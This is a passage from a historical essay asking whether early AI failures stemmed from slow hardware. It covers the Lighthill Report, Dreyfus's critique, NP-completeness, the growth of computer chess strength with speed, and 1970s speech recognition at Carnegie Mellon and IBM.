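Computer purchases were part of the dispute from the start. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes how the two main British centres for AI, Edinburgh and Sussex, both wanted money for expensive American machines. Lighthill was a specialist in fluid dynamics with no background in AI. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) found that the Science Research Council steered him beforehand, and that he had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He charged for 39 days' work. These are reasons to check his argument, which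 is easy to do because it rests on arithmetic.

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), published by the council, contains Lighthill's text and replies from four scientists. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system, although he thought both had achieved less than people had hoped. He criticised the work in between, which he called "building robots". It covered vision, language, hand-eye coordination and everyday problem solving, all in miniature worlds such as a table top with coloured blocks. Progress there had been so poor that he doubted whether AI was a single subject.

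He singled out the combinatorial explosion as one general cause of the disappointments. Suppose a program must find the right sequence of 20 steps and has ten choices at each step. There are 10^20 possible sequences. A PDP-10 checking a million sequences a second would need about three million years to try them all, and that speed is generous because it assumes each check takes only one instruction.

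A machine a million times faster would need about three years. That sounds like a great improvement, but it looks much smaller if we ask how far ahead each machine can search in the same time. In just under three hours the PDP-10 checks 10^10 sequences, enough to search ten steps ahead. The faster machine checks 10^16, enough for sixteen. The general rule is

extra steps = log(speed-up) ÷ log(choices at each step) = 6 ÷ 1 = 6.

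If an exhaustive search has ten choices at each step, each millionfold increase in computing power lets it look six steps further ahead. With 35 choices, roughly the number of legal moves in a chess position, the same increase adds only about four steps.

Lighthill wrote that in programs that search for mathematical proofs by general logical procedures, the combinatorial explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He attributed this view to the people who had worked on those programs.

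Reducing the number of choices helps far more. If a programmer can rule out seven of the ten choices at each step, 3^20 sequences remain, or about 3.5 billion, and the original PDP-10 can get through them in an hour. A machine a million times faster can then look nearly thirteen steps further ahead, instead of six. Lighthill's remark about cancelling leaves out that extra speed helps a program much more if it knows something about its subject.

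Lighthill knew that programmers used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to cut down the choices, but he objected that the heuristics came from people. DENDRAL identified molecules well because its designers had studied the chemistry in detail, and chess programs got what strength they had from human judgement about good positions. Whenever researchers tried to write a program that could handle any subject, it failed because the number of choices grew too fast. Lighthill concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever". He also reported that people who had studied the work commonly believed that no general system able to learn and to use a large store of knowledge would appear in the twentieth century.

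That forecast was correct, but Lighthill refused to speculate about anything after 2000. Some of his narrower judgements later proved too pessimistic. He called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", but banks were using computers to read handwritten cheques before the end of the century.

### What his critics answered

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied to Lighthill that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. He thought it irrelevant that people supplied the heuristics, since the research aimed to find out how a program could use them. Lighthill doubted that heuristics would ever cope with a large store of knowledge, and Sutherland called this doubt "almost an act of faith". He pointed out that nobody could guarantee success or prove it impossible.

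But Sutherland also conceded that no solution was "in sight" to making a program create its own heuristics. This matters because if a person has to supply the heuristics for each new subject, researchers can build any number of specialised programs without coming closer to a general one, which is what Lighthill said had happened.

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his 1974 response to Lighthill's report, McCarthy agreed with Sutherland that the combinatorial explosion was already well known and admitted that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general heuristics for proving theorems. He thought the real difficulty was finding a form in which a computer could store knowledge about the world. He wrote that most researchers expected to need more progress on this before programs could acquire knowledge for themselves. He did not blame slow computers for anything. Lighthill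 had praised automatic landing systems for aircraft as a success of ordinary engineering. McCarthy answered that they rely on radio signals and a runway guaranteed to be clear, and that a system that had to find an unprepared dirt strip by sight and tell whether there were cows on it would need AI.

The best evidence against Lighthill was that people had already found ways to control some combinatorial explosions. Michie gave the example of interpreting a drawing of flat-sided blocks, where each line may be an edge that sticks out, an edge that goes in, the outline of a block that hides something, a crack or the border of a shadow. At a corner where two lines meet, there are about 2,500 ways to label the lines, but only 80 can occur in a real scene. At some more complicated corners, the number falls from about six million to 300 or fewer. Each line must also have the same label at both ends,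 so labelling one corner restricts its neighbours, and often very few labellings of the whole drawing remain possible. This saves far more work than a millionfold faster computer would. However, it relies on a theory of solid shapes that people had worked out, and it applies only to scenes made of blocks.

A more general shortcut already existed. In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published a method for finding the shortest path through a network, now known as A*. It ranks each partial route by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left, such as the straight-line distance to the destination, and always extends the route with the lowest total. They proved that the method finds the shortest route if the estimate is never too high. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who mostly agreed with Lighthill, mentioned it as an exception. Di Tomaso notes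 in *How to fail and be successful* (2021) that navigation software still uses it.

Finding a route also shows that a problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be easy. In a city of 20 by 20 blocks, there are about 138 billion ways to walk from one corner to the opposite one without ever moving away from the destination. A program can avoid checking most of them by recording the best way to reach each of the city's 441 street corners. The combinatorial explosion makes a problem too hard only if nobody can find a better method than listing the possibilities one by one.

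Even the people asking for better hardware in 1973 were not making Moravec's argument. Michie wrote that he wanted a PDP-10 mainly for access to the growing stock of programs that American laboratories had written for it, and less for its speed. Sutherland wanted one for the same reason.

In June 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London, and the BBC filmed it. AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017) has the recording. The programme's billing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, describes him as very pessimistic that computers, "even the very largest", could give robots anything like human intelligence. Di Tomaso thought the scientists' defence looked weak, and that only McCarthy maintained that machine intelligence was achievable fairly soon with the tools of the time. In his notes for the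 evening, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy asks why anyone should call the field a failure after 25 years when the job might take a long time.

McCarthy (1974) later told the producer in a letter that the editing had been fair, but he had one minor complaint. The BBC had cut Lighthill's remark that his own subject, fluid dynamics, was also to some extent played out, but had kept McCarthy's dig at the remark. McCarthy thought that scientists who knew mathematics and physics better than they knew AI could have used the remark to calibrate Lighthill's pessimism about AI.

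The combinatorial explosion alone is not enough reason to doubt "even the very largest" computers. A brain that worked by listing possibilities would face the same explosion, yet people hold conversations and cross crowded rooms, so brains must have some way of avoiding it. Lighthill did not prove that computers cannot use it too. He suggested, only as a possibility, that the brain's specialised hardware might have powers of self-organisation that no software could reproduce.

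### Problems with no known fast method

Mathematicians were meanwhile asking whether a shortcut always exists. In 1971 Stephen Cook, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, published a paper on the difficulty of proving theorems. It centred on a puzzle called satisfiability, in which each variable is either true or false and the goal is to determine whether any choice of values meets every condition on a list, such as "A is true or B is false". Checking a proposed answer is easy, because a computer only has to go down the list. Finding one by trial and error is much harder, because 100 variables allow about 10^30 combinations.

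Cook proved that satisfiability is as hard as any problem whose answers are quick to check, because a computer can quickly translate every such problem into it. "Quick" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. For size 100, the cube is a million steps, which is trivial compared with 10^30.

A problem is NP-complete if its answers are quick to check and every other problem with quickly checkable answers translates quickly into it. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete. They include scheduling jobs before their deadlines, packing items to an exact total weight, and finding a round trip that visits every point in a network once. A quick method for any of them would give a quick method for all. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but Cook and Karp did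 not prove this.

If they are right, the limit applies to every ordinary computer, however fast. A millionfold increase in speed lets a method that tries every combination of true and false handle only about 20 more variables. This looks like the proof that Sutherland said nobody had, and many of the tasks that interested AI researchers, such as planning and scheduling, turned out to be at least this hard.

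However, the result is about the worst case. If no quick method exists, every method is slow on some inputs, but those may be inputs that nobody cares about. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque tested this on random satisfiability puzzles with three variables in each condition. Puzzles with about 4.3 conditions for every variable were very hard for their program. It soon found an answer when there were far fewer conditions, or a contradiction when there were far more. Programs have since solved many industrial satisfiability problems with huge numbers of variables.

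Michie's drawings of blocks are an even better example. In the 1980s Lefteris Kirousis and Christos Papadimitriou proved that labelling such drawings is NP-complete. But in the early 1970s David Waltz had already written a program at MIT that labelled ordinary drawings in time roughly proportional to the number of lines. The drawings that make the problem hard are contrived, and a robot looking at a table is unlikely to encounter them.

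The theory does not show that typical cases are easy either. Modern encryption depends on problems whose typical cases seem to be hard. Researchers usually have to find out whether a problem's typical cases are easy by trying to solve them, and a fast computer helps with that.

Another reason NP-completeness cannot explain the failures of the 1970s is that the goal was a machine that could see, talk and plan about as well as a person, not one that could schedule every possible factory perfectly. People don't solve the worst cases either. They accept a good schedule instead of the best one, and they sometimes fail.

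The same reply also answers an older argument that did apply to every possible machine. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube claimed that machine intelligence conflicts with Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Muehlhauser points out that Taube never seems to have explained why a machine can't be intelligent without violating the theorem if a human brain can.

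### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s, published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* through the RAND Corporation in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He noticed that AI projects tended to succeed quickly on something simple and then slow down. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had got mercury out of what looked like dirt and so kept expecting to get gold out of lead.

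Dreyfus thought people had several abilities that the programs lacked. A strong chess player is dimly aware of the whole board and feels that one area is weak before calculating any moves, whereas a program has to count through the alternatives. People also pick out what is essential in a problem and ignore the rest. They follow a sentence without first settling every ambiguity, and they recognise a face without checking a list of features.

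Behind these examples is an argument about rules. Take the rule that drivers stop at a red light. It has exceptions, for instance when a police officer waves the traffic through. A programmer can add that exception, but the program then needs a rule for recognising police officers, and another for the man in fancy dress who is only pretending to be one. Every rule depends on a judgement about what kind of situation this is, and a program made of rules can make that judgement only with more rules. Dreyfus argued that people escape the regress because they are already in a situation that they understand, thanks to their bodies, their needs and their upbringing. A faster computer would get through the rules sooner, but this does not help if the list can never be complete. (The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made a related objection to machine translation in 1960.)

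AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus or mocked him. Muehlhauser expected to agree with them, but changed his mind when he read the 1965 paper for his own study. He judged the critique of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", and found that the few researchers who answered Dreyfus had often misrepresented him. Muehlhauser did not explain his verdict in detail, and he admits that he read the paper with fifty years of hindsight. But people in the field reported problems at the time that supported Dreyfus's critique. Formal rules had proved unmanageable even in Michie's robot world, which had only two places, and Sutherland could not say how a program would find its own heuristics.

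It is less clear how much Dreyfus was ruling out. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", but according to Muehlhauser, other passages make clear that he meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the day. Dreyfus cited Claude Shannon in support, but Shannon's position was more careful. At a panel discussion in 1961, Shannon said that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. He added that the imitation might be very slow, and that somebody would first have to describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could do. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a new type of computer, in which large groups of parts work together and no single part has a job that is easy to describe. He expected the hardware to be ready if people could solve that design problem within a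 few years.

Shannon's description fits a modern neural network quite well, except that the network runs as a program on digital chips. A language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text. Nobody writes rules about city councilmen for it, yet by 2019 such models could work out who "they" are in sentences like Winograd's more than 90% of the time. The language models of 2025 and 2026 converse about almost any subject and carry out long programming jobs. Dreyfus was wrong if he meant that no digital computer could ever do such things, but the history of AI since then supports him if he meant that nobody would make a computer do them by writing down rules.

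His defenders take the second reading, and say that AI succeeded by giving up the approach he attacked. They did not invent this defence after the fact, since in 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published an essay that welcomed the revival of neural networks. (Minsky and Papert's 1969 theorems had applied only to simple networks.) But the brothers warned that a network could learn from its own experience to generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a humanlike body.

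Language models have no such body, so they seem to count against the warning. A defender can reply that they learn from text by people who do have bodies and needs, and so borrow a human sense of what matters. That may well be true, but it means a machine can use this sense without having a body, which removes most of the warning's importance. The warning applies more strongly to Michie's trip to the tobacconist, because people have never written down much of what they know about stairs and doors.

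### Which objections faster machines could answer

Faster machines could answer more of Lighthill's complaints than he implied. He wrote that a large computer had been "just sufficient" for a slow conversation about blocks on a table top. He found it discouraging that computers took so long to tell everyday objects apart, and he listed limited computer power among the reasons robots worked in toy worlds. He thought the 1970s "not the right decade" to start building teaching machines that used ordinary language, partly because of the computer capacity they would need. In all these cases the task does not explode in size. A picture of a room, for example, has the same number of pixels however good the computer is. A program that recognises a cup in an hour will do it in a few thousandths of a second on a machine a million times faster.

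A faster computer hardly helps a program that searches blindly unless the answer is only a few steps beyond the old limit. No realistic increase in speed is enough to solve the worst cases of NP-complete problems, but AI does not depend on solving those cases.

The need for people to supply the knowledge is harder to classify. Running the programs of 1972 on the computers of 2026 would not have answered Lighthill or Dreyfus on this, because the same rules would have failed at the same points, only sooner. Researchers answered them with a different kind of program, which finds its own shortcuts in examples, as Sutherland had hoped. Such programs do an enormous amount of arithmetic while they learn. The sceptics were therefore right that the methods of the time would fail on any machine, but this does not show that the machines were good enough for better methods.

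## Did computer chess need only faster machines?

Chess is the strongest evidence for the hardware explanation. Claude Shannon described the basic method in 1950, and the machine that beat the world champion 47 years later still used it, but ran much faster. Chess programmers also got fast computers long before most other AI researchers. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) attributes the success to "a handful of good ideas" and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

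### How a program chooses a move

A chess program looks ahead, scores the positions it reaches and works backwards to the best move. A typical scoring formula counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as a little over 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as about 9. The formula then adjusts the total for things like an exposed king or badly placed pawns, according to Regan in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*.

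The program can skip much of this work without changing its choice. Suppose it is comparing two moves, A and B, and the opponent has three replies to each. After A, the replies leave the program ahead by 1, 3 and 2 pawns. The opponent will pick the first, so A is worth +1. The first reply to B leaves the program 2 pawns behind. The program can stop there, because B can't be worth more than −2 whatever the other replies are, and that is worse than A. It has scored four positions instead of six. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, and it saves far more work in deeper searches. If there are ten moves at each turn and the program always examines the best one first, a search six turns deep scores about 2,000 positions instead of a million.

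A faster machine helps a good chess program much more than a poor one. By Lighthill's arithmetic, a computer a million times faster sees only about four turns further, but pruning increases that gain. Regan estimates that good pruning reduces the effective number of moves at each turn from about 35 to about 6, so the same speedup adds nearly eight turns. Later programs got the number below 2, mainly by searching unpromising moves less deeply, though their methods, unlike alpha-beta pruning, can miss a good move. At 2, a millionfold increase in speed adds about twenty turns.

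### From Levy's bet to Deep Blue

The Elo scale measures players' strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points in their games. Masters start at about 2200 and grandmasters at 2500, and Garry Kasparov's highest rating was 2851.

Early programs were nowhere near this. Alan Turing had to work through his chess procedure by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes to choose each move. Simon had expected a computer champion by 1967. That year, a program entered a tournament for the first time, drawing one game and losing four, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022).

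The following August, David Levy, the Scottish champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy bet him £500 that it wouldn't, and Donald Michie took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

Levy saw no point in a formal match until 1977, when a program from Northwestern University began doing well. Its early versions had examined only a few plausible moves at each turn, roughly as a person does. David Slate and Larry Atkin grew unhappy with this and rewrote the program in 1973 to search every legal move to a given depth. Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* describes two other improvements. The program stored positions it had already scored, in case it reached them again by another route, and it searched in rounds, each deeper than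 the last.

A 1976 tournament against human players in California came close to a controlled test of hardware. Frey reports in *CHESS 4.5* that the program was unchanged from the 1975 computer championship but ran on a more powerful machine. Slate and Atkin thought it played at about class C, and one opponent called it the strongest 1572-rated player he had ever seen. It won all five games against people rated between 1693 and 1784, which a true 1572 player would have had well under a 1% chance of doing. The faster computer probably made the difference, although Slate and Atkin may have underrated the program beforehand.

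In February 1977 it won the Minnesota Open on a Control Data Cyber 176, which Moravec described as about 20 times as fast as earlier chess computers. Levy still beat it that April. In 1978 he won his bet by beating a later version 4.5 to 1.5, though *Chess and Informatics* records that he lost one game.

Engineers then began building computers specially for chess. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle at Bell Labs, and a group at Carnegie Mellon University built Deep Thought. Members of that group moved to IBM and built Deep Blue. The speeds below come from Frey's book and *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001).

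| Year | Machine | Positions a second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Northwestern program on the Cyber 176 | 3,600 | Lost to Levy |
| 1978 | Belle | 5,000 | Beat the Northwestern program |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 700,000 | First machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament |
| 1996 | Deep Blue, first version | 50–100 million | Lost to Kasparov, 4–2 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue, second version | 126 million | Beat Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 |

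If Moravec's factor of 20 is right, the Northwestern program would have examined only about 180 positions a second on the older computers.

Between the matches in the last two rows, IBM's team more than doubled the number of chess chips, to 480. But the team had decided that the search was already good enough, and Campbell and colleagues spent most of their time on the scoring formula, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) wrote that speed, "though secondary, remained important". Six games are too few to show which change won the match or, as AI Impacts points out, that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

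### How much strength does speed buy?

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson tested the effect of looking further ahead by making Belle play against itself, with the two sides identical except that one looked one turn deeper. In twenty-game matches, the three-turn version scored 4 points against the four-turn version, and the four-turn version scored 5.5 against the five-turn version. These results correspond to Elo gaps of about 240 and 170 points. Regan summarizes the experiment as a gain of about 200 points for each extra turn, and says that a follow-up by Condon and Thompson found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven. If each extra turn takes six times as much computing, 200 points a turn comes to about 260 points for every tenfold increase in speed. The Deep Blue team later planned on 200 points for the same increase.

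Deep Blue in 1997 was about 35,000 times as fast as the Northwestern program in 1978, or about four and a half tenfold steps. At 200 points a step, speed alone should have added about 900 points. Regan estimated both machines' ratings from the quality of their moves, and got 2120 for the Northwestern program and 2850 for Deep Blue. That is a gain of only 730 points, even though Deep Blue also had a much better scoring formula. The margins of error are very wide (490 points either way for the first figure), but if these estimates are roughly right, extra speed was worth less than 200 points a step by then.

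In 1990 two groups forecast what more speed would do. Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues projected a rating of 3400 for a machine that searched 14 or 15 turns deep. Deep Blue searched about 12 turns deep in three minutes and was roughly as good as Kasparov, so Hsu's group was too optimistic. Berliner's group was too pessimistic, but Deep Blue doesn't refute its argument that depth alone was not enough, because IBM added chess knowledge as well as search depth.

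In records from 1957 to 2019, Thompson, Ge and Manso found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points, and that computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. They attribute only the remaining 12% to other causes, such as better algorithms. This can't be the right way to divide the credit, because programs improved over the same decades as computers did, and the correlation between computing power and strength reflects both. Separating the two effects requires running a new program on an old machine, or an old program on a new one.

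### Swapping the programs and the machines

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tried the first of these swaps with Stockfish 8, a leading program released in 2016. He simulated older computers by limiting how many positions the program could search. He then played 10,000 games between faster and slower versions and some older programs, and matched the results to the speeds of real machines. On a computer from about 2019, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. Its rating dropped to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, the speed of an ordinary desktop computer from 1994.

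So a good enough program could have matched Kasparov on a home computer three years before Deep Blue did. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue's chips did the chess work of a 3 million MIPS computer, 44,000 times as fast as the home computer. That comparison is rough, because the chips could only play chess. Hippke estimates that modern methods need 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the ordinary programs of the time. Regan describes a match in which a current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times faster.

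The opposite swap, running an old program on new hardware, is harder to measure. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, on a modern computer against Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed that the gap was huge but not how large it was. He got a usable answer by comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one, while desktop computers had become about 8 times faster in those years. That is three doublings from hardware and five from software. Measured in rating points, Hippke put the hardware share at 30 to 50%. He tested only fast games, and the split could be different at tournament speed.

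These shares depend heavily on the period, because a slow machine gains far more from a doubling of speed than a fast one. In a test of Houdini 3, another strong program, doubling the positions searched per move from 2,000 to 4,000 added 303 points, while doubling them from 2 million to 4 million added 79. So hardware probably mattered more in the 1970s than between 2013 and 2021.

### How well could a 1970s computer have played?

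Hippke's result allows a rough estimate for a PDP-10, which ran at about 1 MIPS, or 68 MIPS halved six times. If each halving lowers the rating by 100 to 175 points, Stockfish 8 would drop from 2850 to between 1800 and 2250. That is the level of a strong club player or perhaps a weak master, well above the class C that Slate and Atkin claimed for their program in 1976.

Real machines suggest that this is about right. Many chess computers sold in the 1980s used the 6502, a simple processor introduced in 1975. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) starts with one from 1984 that ran at 4 megahertz and had a rating of 1631. By 1993 another programmer had reached 1950 on the same processor at 5 megahertz, according to the Swedish rating list, as cited in *The future of computer chess* (Blass, 2025). The slightly higher speed might explain 30 to 50 of the extra points. Most of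 the rest must have come from better programming, and some from more memory.

Memory is the main reason to be cautious. Hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte, nearly a thousand times what a PDP-10 had. He found that the amount makes little difference on modern computers, but nobody has shown that this holds down to one megabyte. In the discussion where Blass gave the 1950 figure, the user mclane (2025) suggested that a new method may really be progress in hardware if it doesn't fit into the 64 kilobytes of program memory in those old chess computers. That limit seems too strict for a PDP-10, which had room for a larger program, but it does rule out the big neural networks in some recent chess programs.

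If the Cyber 176 that Levy beat managed even 10 MIPS, a tenth of the speed of the largest scientific computers, the same arithmetic gives Stockfish 8 a rating of about 2350 to 2550 on it. Levy's rating was 2380. McCarthy may therefore have lost his bet for lack of a good enough program, as his view of AI in general would suggest. But the world champion that Simon predicted looks out of reach on a 1 MIPS machine, by 600 points or more, even with the methods of 2016.

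As with Moravec's vision programs, though, the running time of a finished program leaves out the computing used to develop it. Programmers now set the weights in their scoring formulas by playing enormous numbers of test games. At three minutes a move, a game of 40 moves a side takes four hours, so 10,000 such games would have taken a 1970s computer more than four and a half years. Slate and Atkin could not have tuned a program like Stockfish this way on the Cyber 176, even if they had thought of it.

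### Why chess is an unusual case

Chess has a short set of exact rules, so a program can work out precisely what the board will look like after any sequence of moves. Michie's robot can't do the same for everything that might happen on its way to the tobacconist. A chess program can also play against itself all night without anyone watching, and the games produce a clear score. A programmer can therefore find out whether a change to the program helped, which a researcher working on common sense often can't. One participant in the online discussion *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* gave a different reason for calling chess far from typical of AI, which is that its unusually long history implies unusually slow progress.

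Chess programmers were also lucky to have unusually fast computers. Moravec told Hanson that the Control Data and Cray supercomputers they used were being tested before delivery to nuclear weapons laboratories. Later, IBM paid for custom chips because beating the world champion was good publicity. The rest of AI was stuck at about 1 MIPS, which makes chess a useful comparison. Chess programs kept improving through the 1970s and 1980s, as the hardware explanation predicts. But chess is only one field, and Hanson noted that many researchers had avoided it because they already thought it depended on processor speed.

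The board game Go shares most of these advantages, but it took computers much longer to master. After each player has moved once, a chess game can be in 400 positions and a game of Go in about 130,000. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. It also needed a new way to judge positions. A chess program can get a fair idea of who is winning by counting the pieces, but nobody had found a formula that simple for Go, so the program had to learn to evaluate positions with neural networks.

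## What did speech and language programs need besides speed?

Unlike a chess program, a program that transcribes speech has no exact rules to follow. It needs knowledge of how people talk, and a translation program needs knowledge of two languages and perhaps of the world as well. In the 1960s and 1970s, most researchers expected to write this knowledge down by hand. Programs eventually succeeded by extracting it from recordings and text, which required more than fast processors.

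### Pierce's attack on speech recognition

In October 1969, John Pierce, the Bell Labs director whom McCarthy and Minsky had failed to persuade in 1961, criticized speech recognition in a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He wrote that general-purpose speech recognition "seems far away" and that special-purpose recognition was "severely limited", according to the abstract reproduced in slides from IEEE (2021). He thought the field attracted money much as "schemes for turning water into gasoline" did, as quoted in KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*.

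Pierce also argued that a machine able to take down ordinary speech would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. In *Whither Speech Recognition?*, Furui (古井, 2015) retells Pierce's example of a noisy train, where native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Both hear the same sound, so the native speakers must be filling the gaps by guessing what someone is likely to say. Bell Labs stopped its own speech recognition research and resumed it some years later, when a researcher arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

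Pierce was fair about what the programs of 1969 could do. The leading ones, such as the one in Vicens's *Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer* (1969), recognised words spoken one at a time. A PDP-10 could handle about 100 words in real time and get 95% of them right.

### Harpy and the ARPA targets

DARPA, then called ARPA, asked a group under Allen Newell whether a much better system was feasible. According to KubeDojo, the group considered a system with a 10,000-word vocabulary that would work over the telephone by 1973, but decided three years was too short. In 1971 it proposed a smaller system for 1976, with targets exact enough for outsiders to check. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, lists the targets. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* compares them with the results of Harpy, a program from his group at Carnegie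 Mellon University.

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many, cooperative | Five |
| Conditions | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | 20 to 30 sample sentences |
| Requests misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% |
| Instructions per second of speech | About 300 million | 28 million |

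Five speakers is a generous reading of "many", but Harpy met or beat the other main targets. The programme's steering committee, in *Speech understanding systems* (1977), put its accuracy on whole sentences at 91%. (A program can get a small word wrong and still carry out the right request.)

Bruce Lowerre designed Harpy after comparing two earlier programs from the same university, according to the abstract of his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*. He started with a hand-written grammar for requests to a document database. A separate program turned this grammar into a network in which every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence, then replaced each word with its possible pronunciations. The finished network had 15,000 points, each representing a short speech sound.

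To recognise a request, Harpy cut the recording into short segments and moved through the network one segment at a time, scoring how well each point matched the sound. When two paths met at the same point, it kept only the better one. The same method makes it easy to find a route through a city with billions of possible routes. Harpy also dropped any path whose score fell too far below the best score, which is called beam search. It usually compared each segment with only about 3% of the network. If several words sounded alike, more paths stayed close to the best score and the program slowed down.

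Newell's group had assumed a 100 MIPS computer. KubeDojo reports that Harpy ran on an old PDP-10 model of 0.35 MIPS, nearly 300 times slower, and took four minutes to process a three-second request. But Harpy needed only about a tenth of the computing the group had allowed for, so a 100 MIPS machine would easily have kept up with the speaker. One of the two earlier programs, James Baker's Dragon, had followed every path through its network. It got 51% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, compared with 69% for the other program, Hearsay-I, but ran five to ten times slower. Beam search let Lowerre keep Dragon's network without following every path.

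Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT who had been in Newell's group, reviewed the programme in 1977. Two other contractors' systems had understood only 44% and 24% of their test sentences, but their tasks were harder. Harpy's grammar allowed about 33 possible next words on average at each point, compared with 196 for the system that scored 44%, so part of Harpy's lead came from an easier language.

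DARPA did not pay for a follow-up, and histories list this programme among the disappointments that led to the cuts of the 1970s. But Reddy called it one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. Both reactions are understandable, because Harpy did what Newell's group had specified but could recognise only the sentences in its grammar. If a person said anything else, Harpy would match it to one of those sentences.

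Computers of the 1970s were fast enough for Harpy's narrow task, but they still slowed the research. Building the network took 13 hours on a KL-10, so changing the grammar and testing it on 100 short requests took most of a day. Reddy counted 10 to 15 design decisions, each with three to ten reasonable options, and estimated between a million and 100 million possible systems. Nobody could judge one decision without a complete working system around it. He blamed the field's slow progress on the number of possible designs. A faster computer would have let his group try more of them, which is Moravec's argument about developing programs.

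Memory was less of an obstacle than it looked, at least at this size. The Carnegie Mellon group had a version working on a PDP-11, a smaller computer, that kept the network on disk and fetched parts as needed. It was about as fast and accurate as the original. For vocabularies above 10,000 words the network would have become very large, and Reddy hoped that better use of disks would solve this too. But the program would still have needed a grammar, and nobody could write out a network of everything that English speakers might say.

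### Guessing by counting

IBM took up speech recognition in 1972 for an odd reason. The company worried that computers would soon be powerful enough for everything its customers wanted, and someone suggested that speech would use up a great deal of computing. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, tells this story. He led the group and had trained in information theory, Shannon's mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. His group treated the speaker's words as the message and the sound as a garbled version of it. Given a sound A, the program looks for the sequence of words W that maximises

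P(A | W) × P(W).

The first factor is the probability of hearing that sound if the speaker said W. The second is the probability that anyone would say W at all. Suppose a recording could be "tell Bob" or "till Bob". If the sound fits "till Bob" twice as well, but people say "tell Bob" fifty times as often, the program calculates that "tell Bob" is 25 times as likely.

The second factor does the guessing that Pierce had described on the noisy train. IBM's group estimated it by counting words, on the crude assumption that each word depends only on the two before it. If "tell Bob" occurs 100 times in a collection of text and "tell Bob that" occurs 20 times, the program gives "that" a probability of 20% after "tell Bob". But a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion sequences of three, and most of them never turn up in any collection. A count of zero would make the program reject a perfectly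 good sentence. The group therefore blended in the frequencies of pairs and single words:

probability of a word = a × (its frequency after the last two words) + b × (its frequency after the last word) + c × (its overall frequency),

where a, b and c add up to 1 and the program chooses them to predict well.

Linguists knew that no model this simple could describe the grammar of English. Jelinek and his colleagues were also "sure" that a proper grammar would do better, but they found that even adding parts of speech did not help. They needed a useful estimate of what people were likely to say, and a model could provide one even if its theory of grammar was wrong.

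Around 1978 the group moved from artificial sentences to real business letters. Its system, Tangora, had a vocabulary of 5,000 words. By 1984 it ran in roughly real time on several specialised IBM processors, as the group had promised management. Users had to pause after every word and train the system to their own voice. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx removed both restrictions in 1987. Reddy (1989), in *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, called it the first system to accurately recognise large-vocabulary, continuous speech from any speaker.

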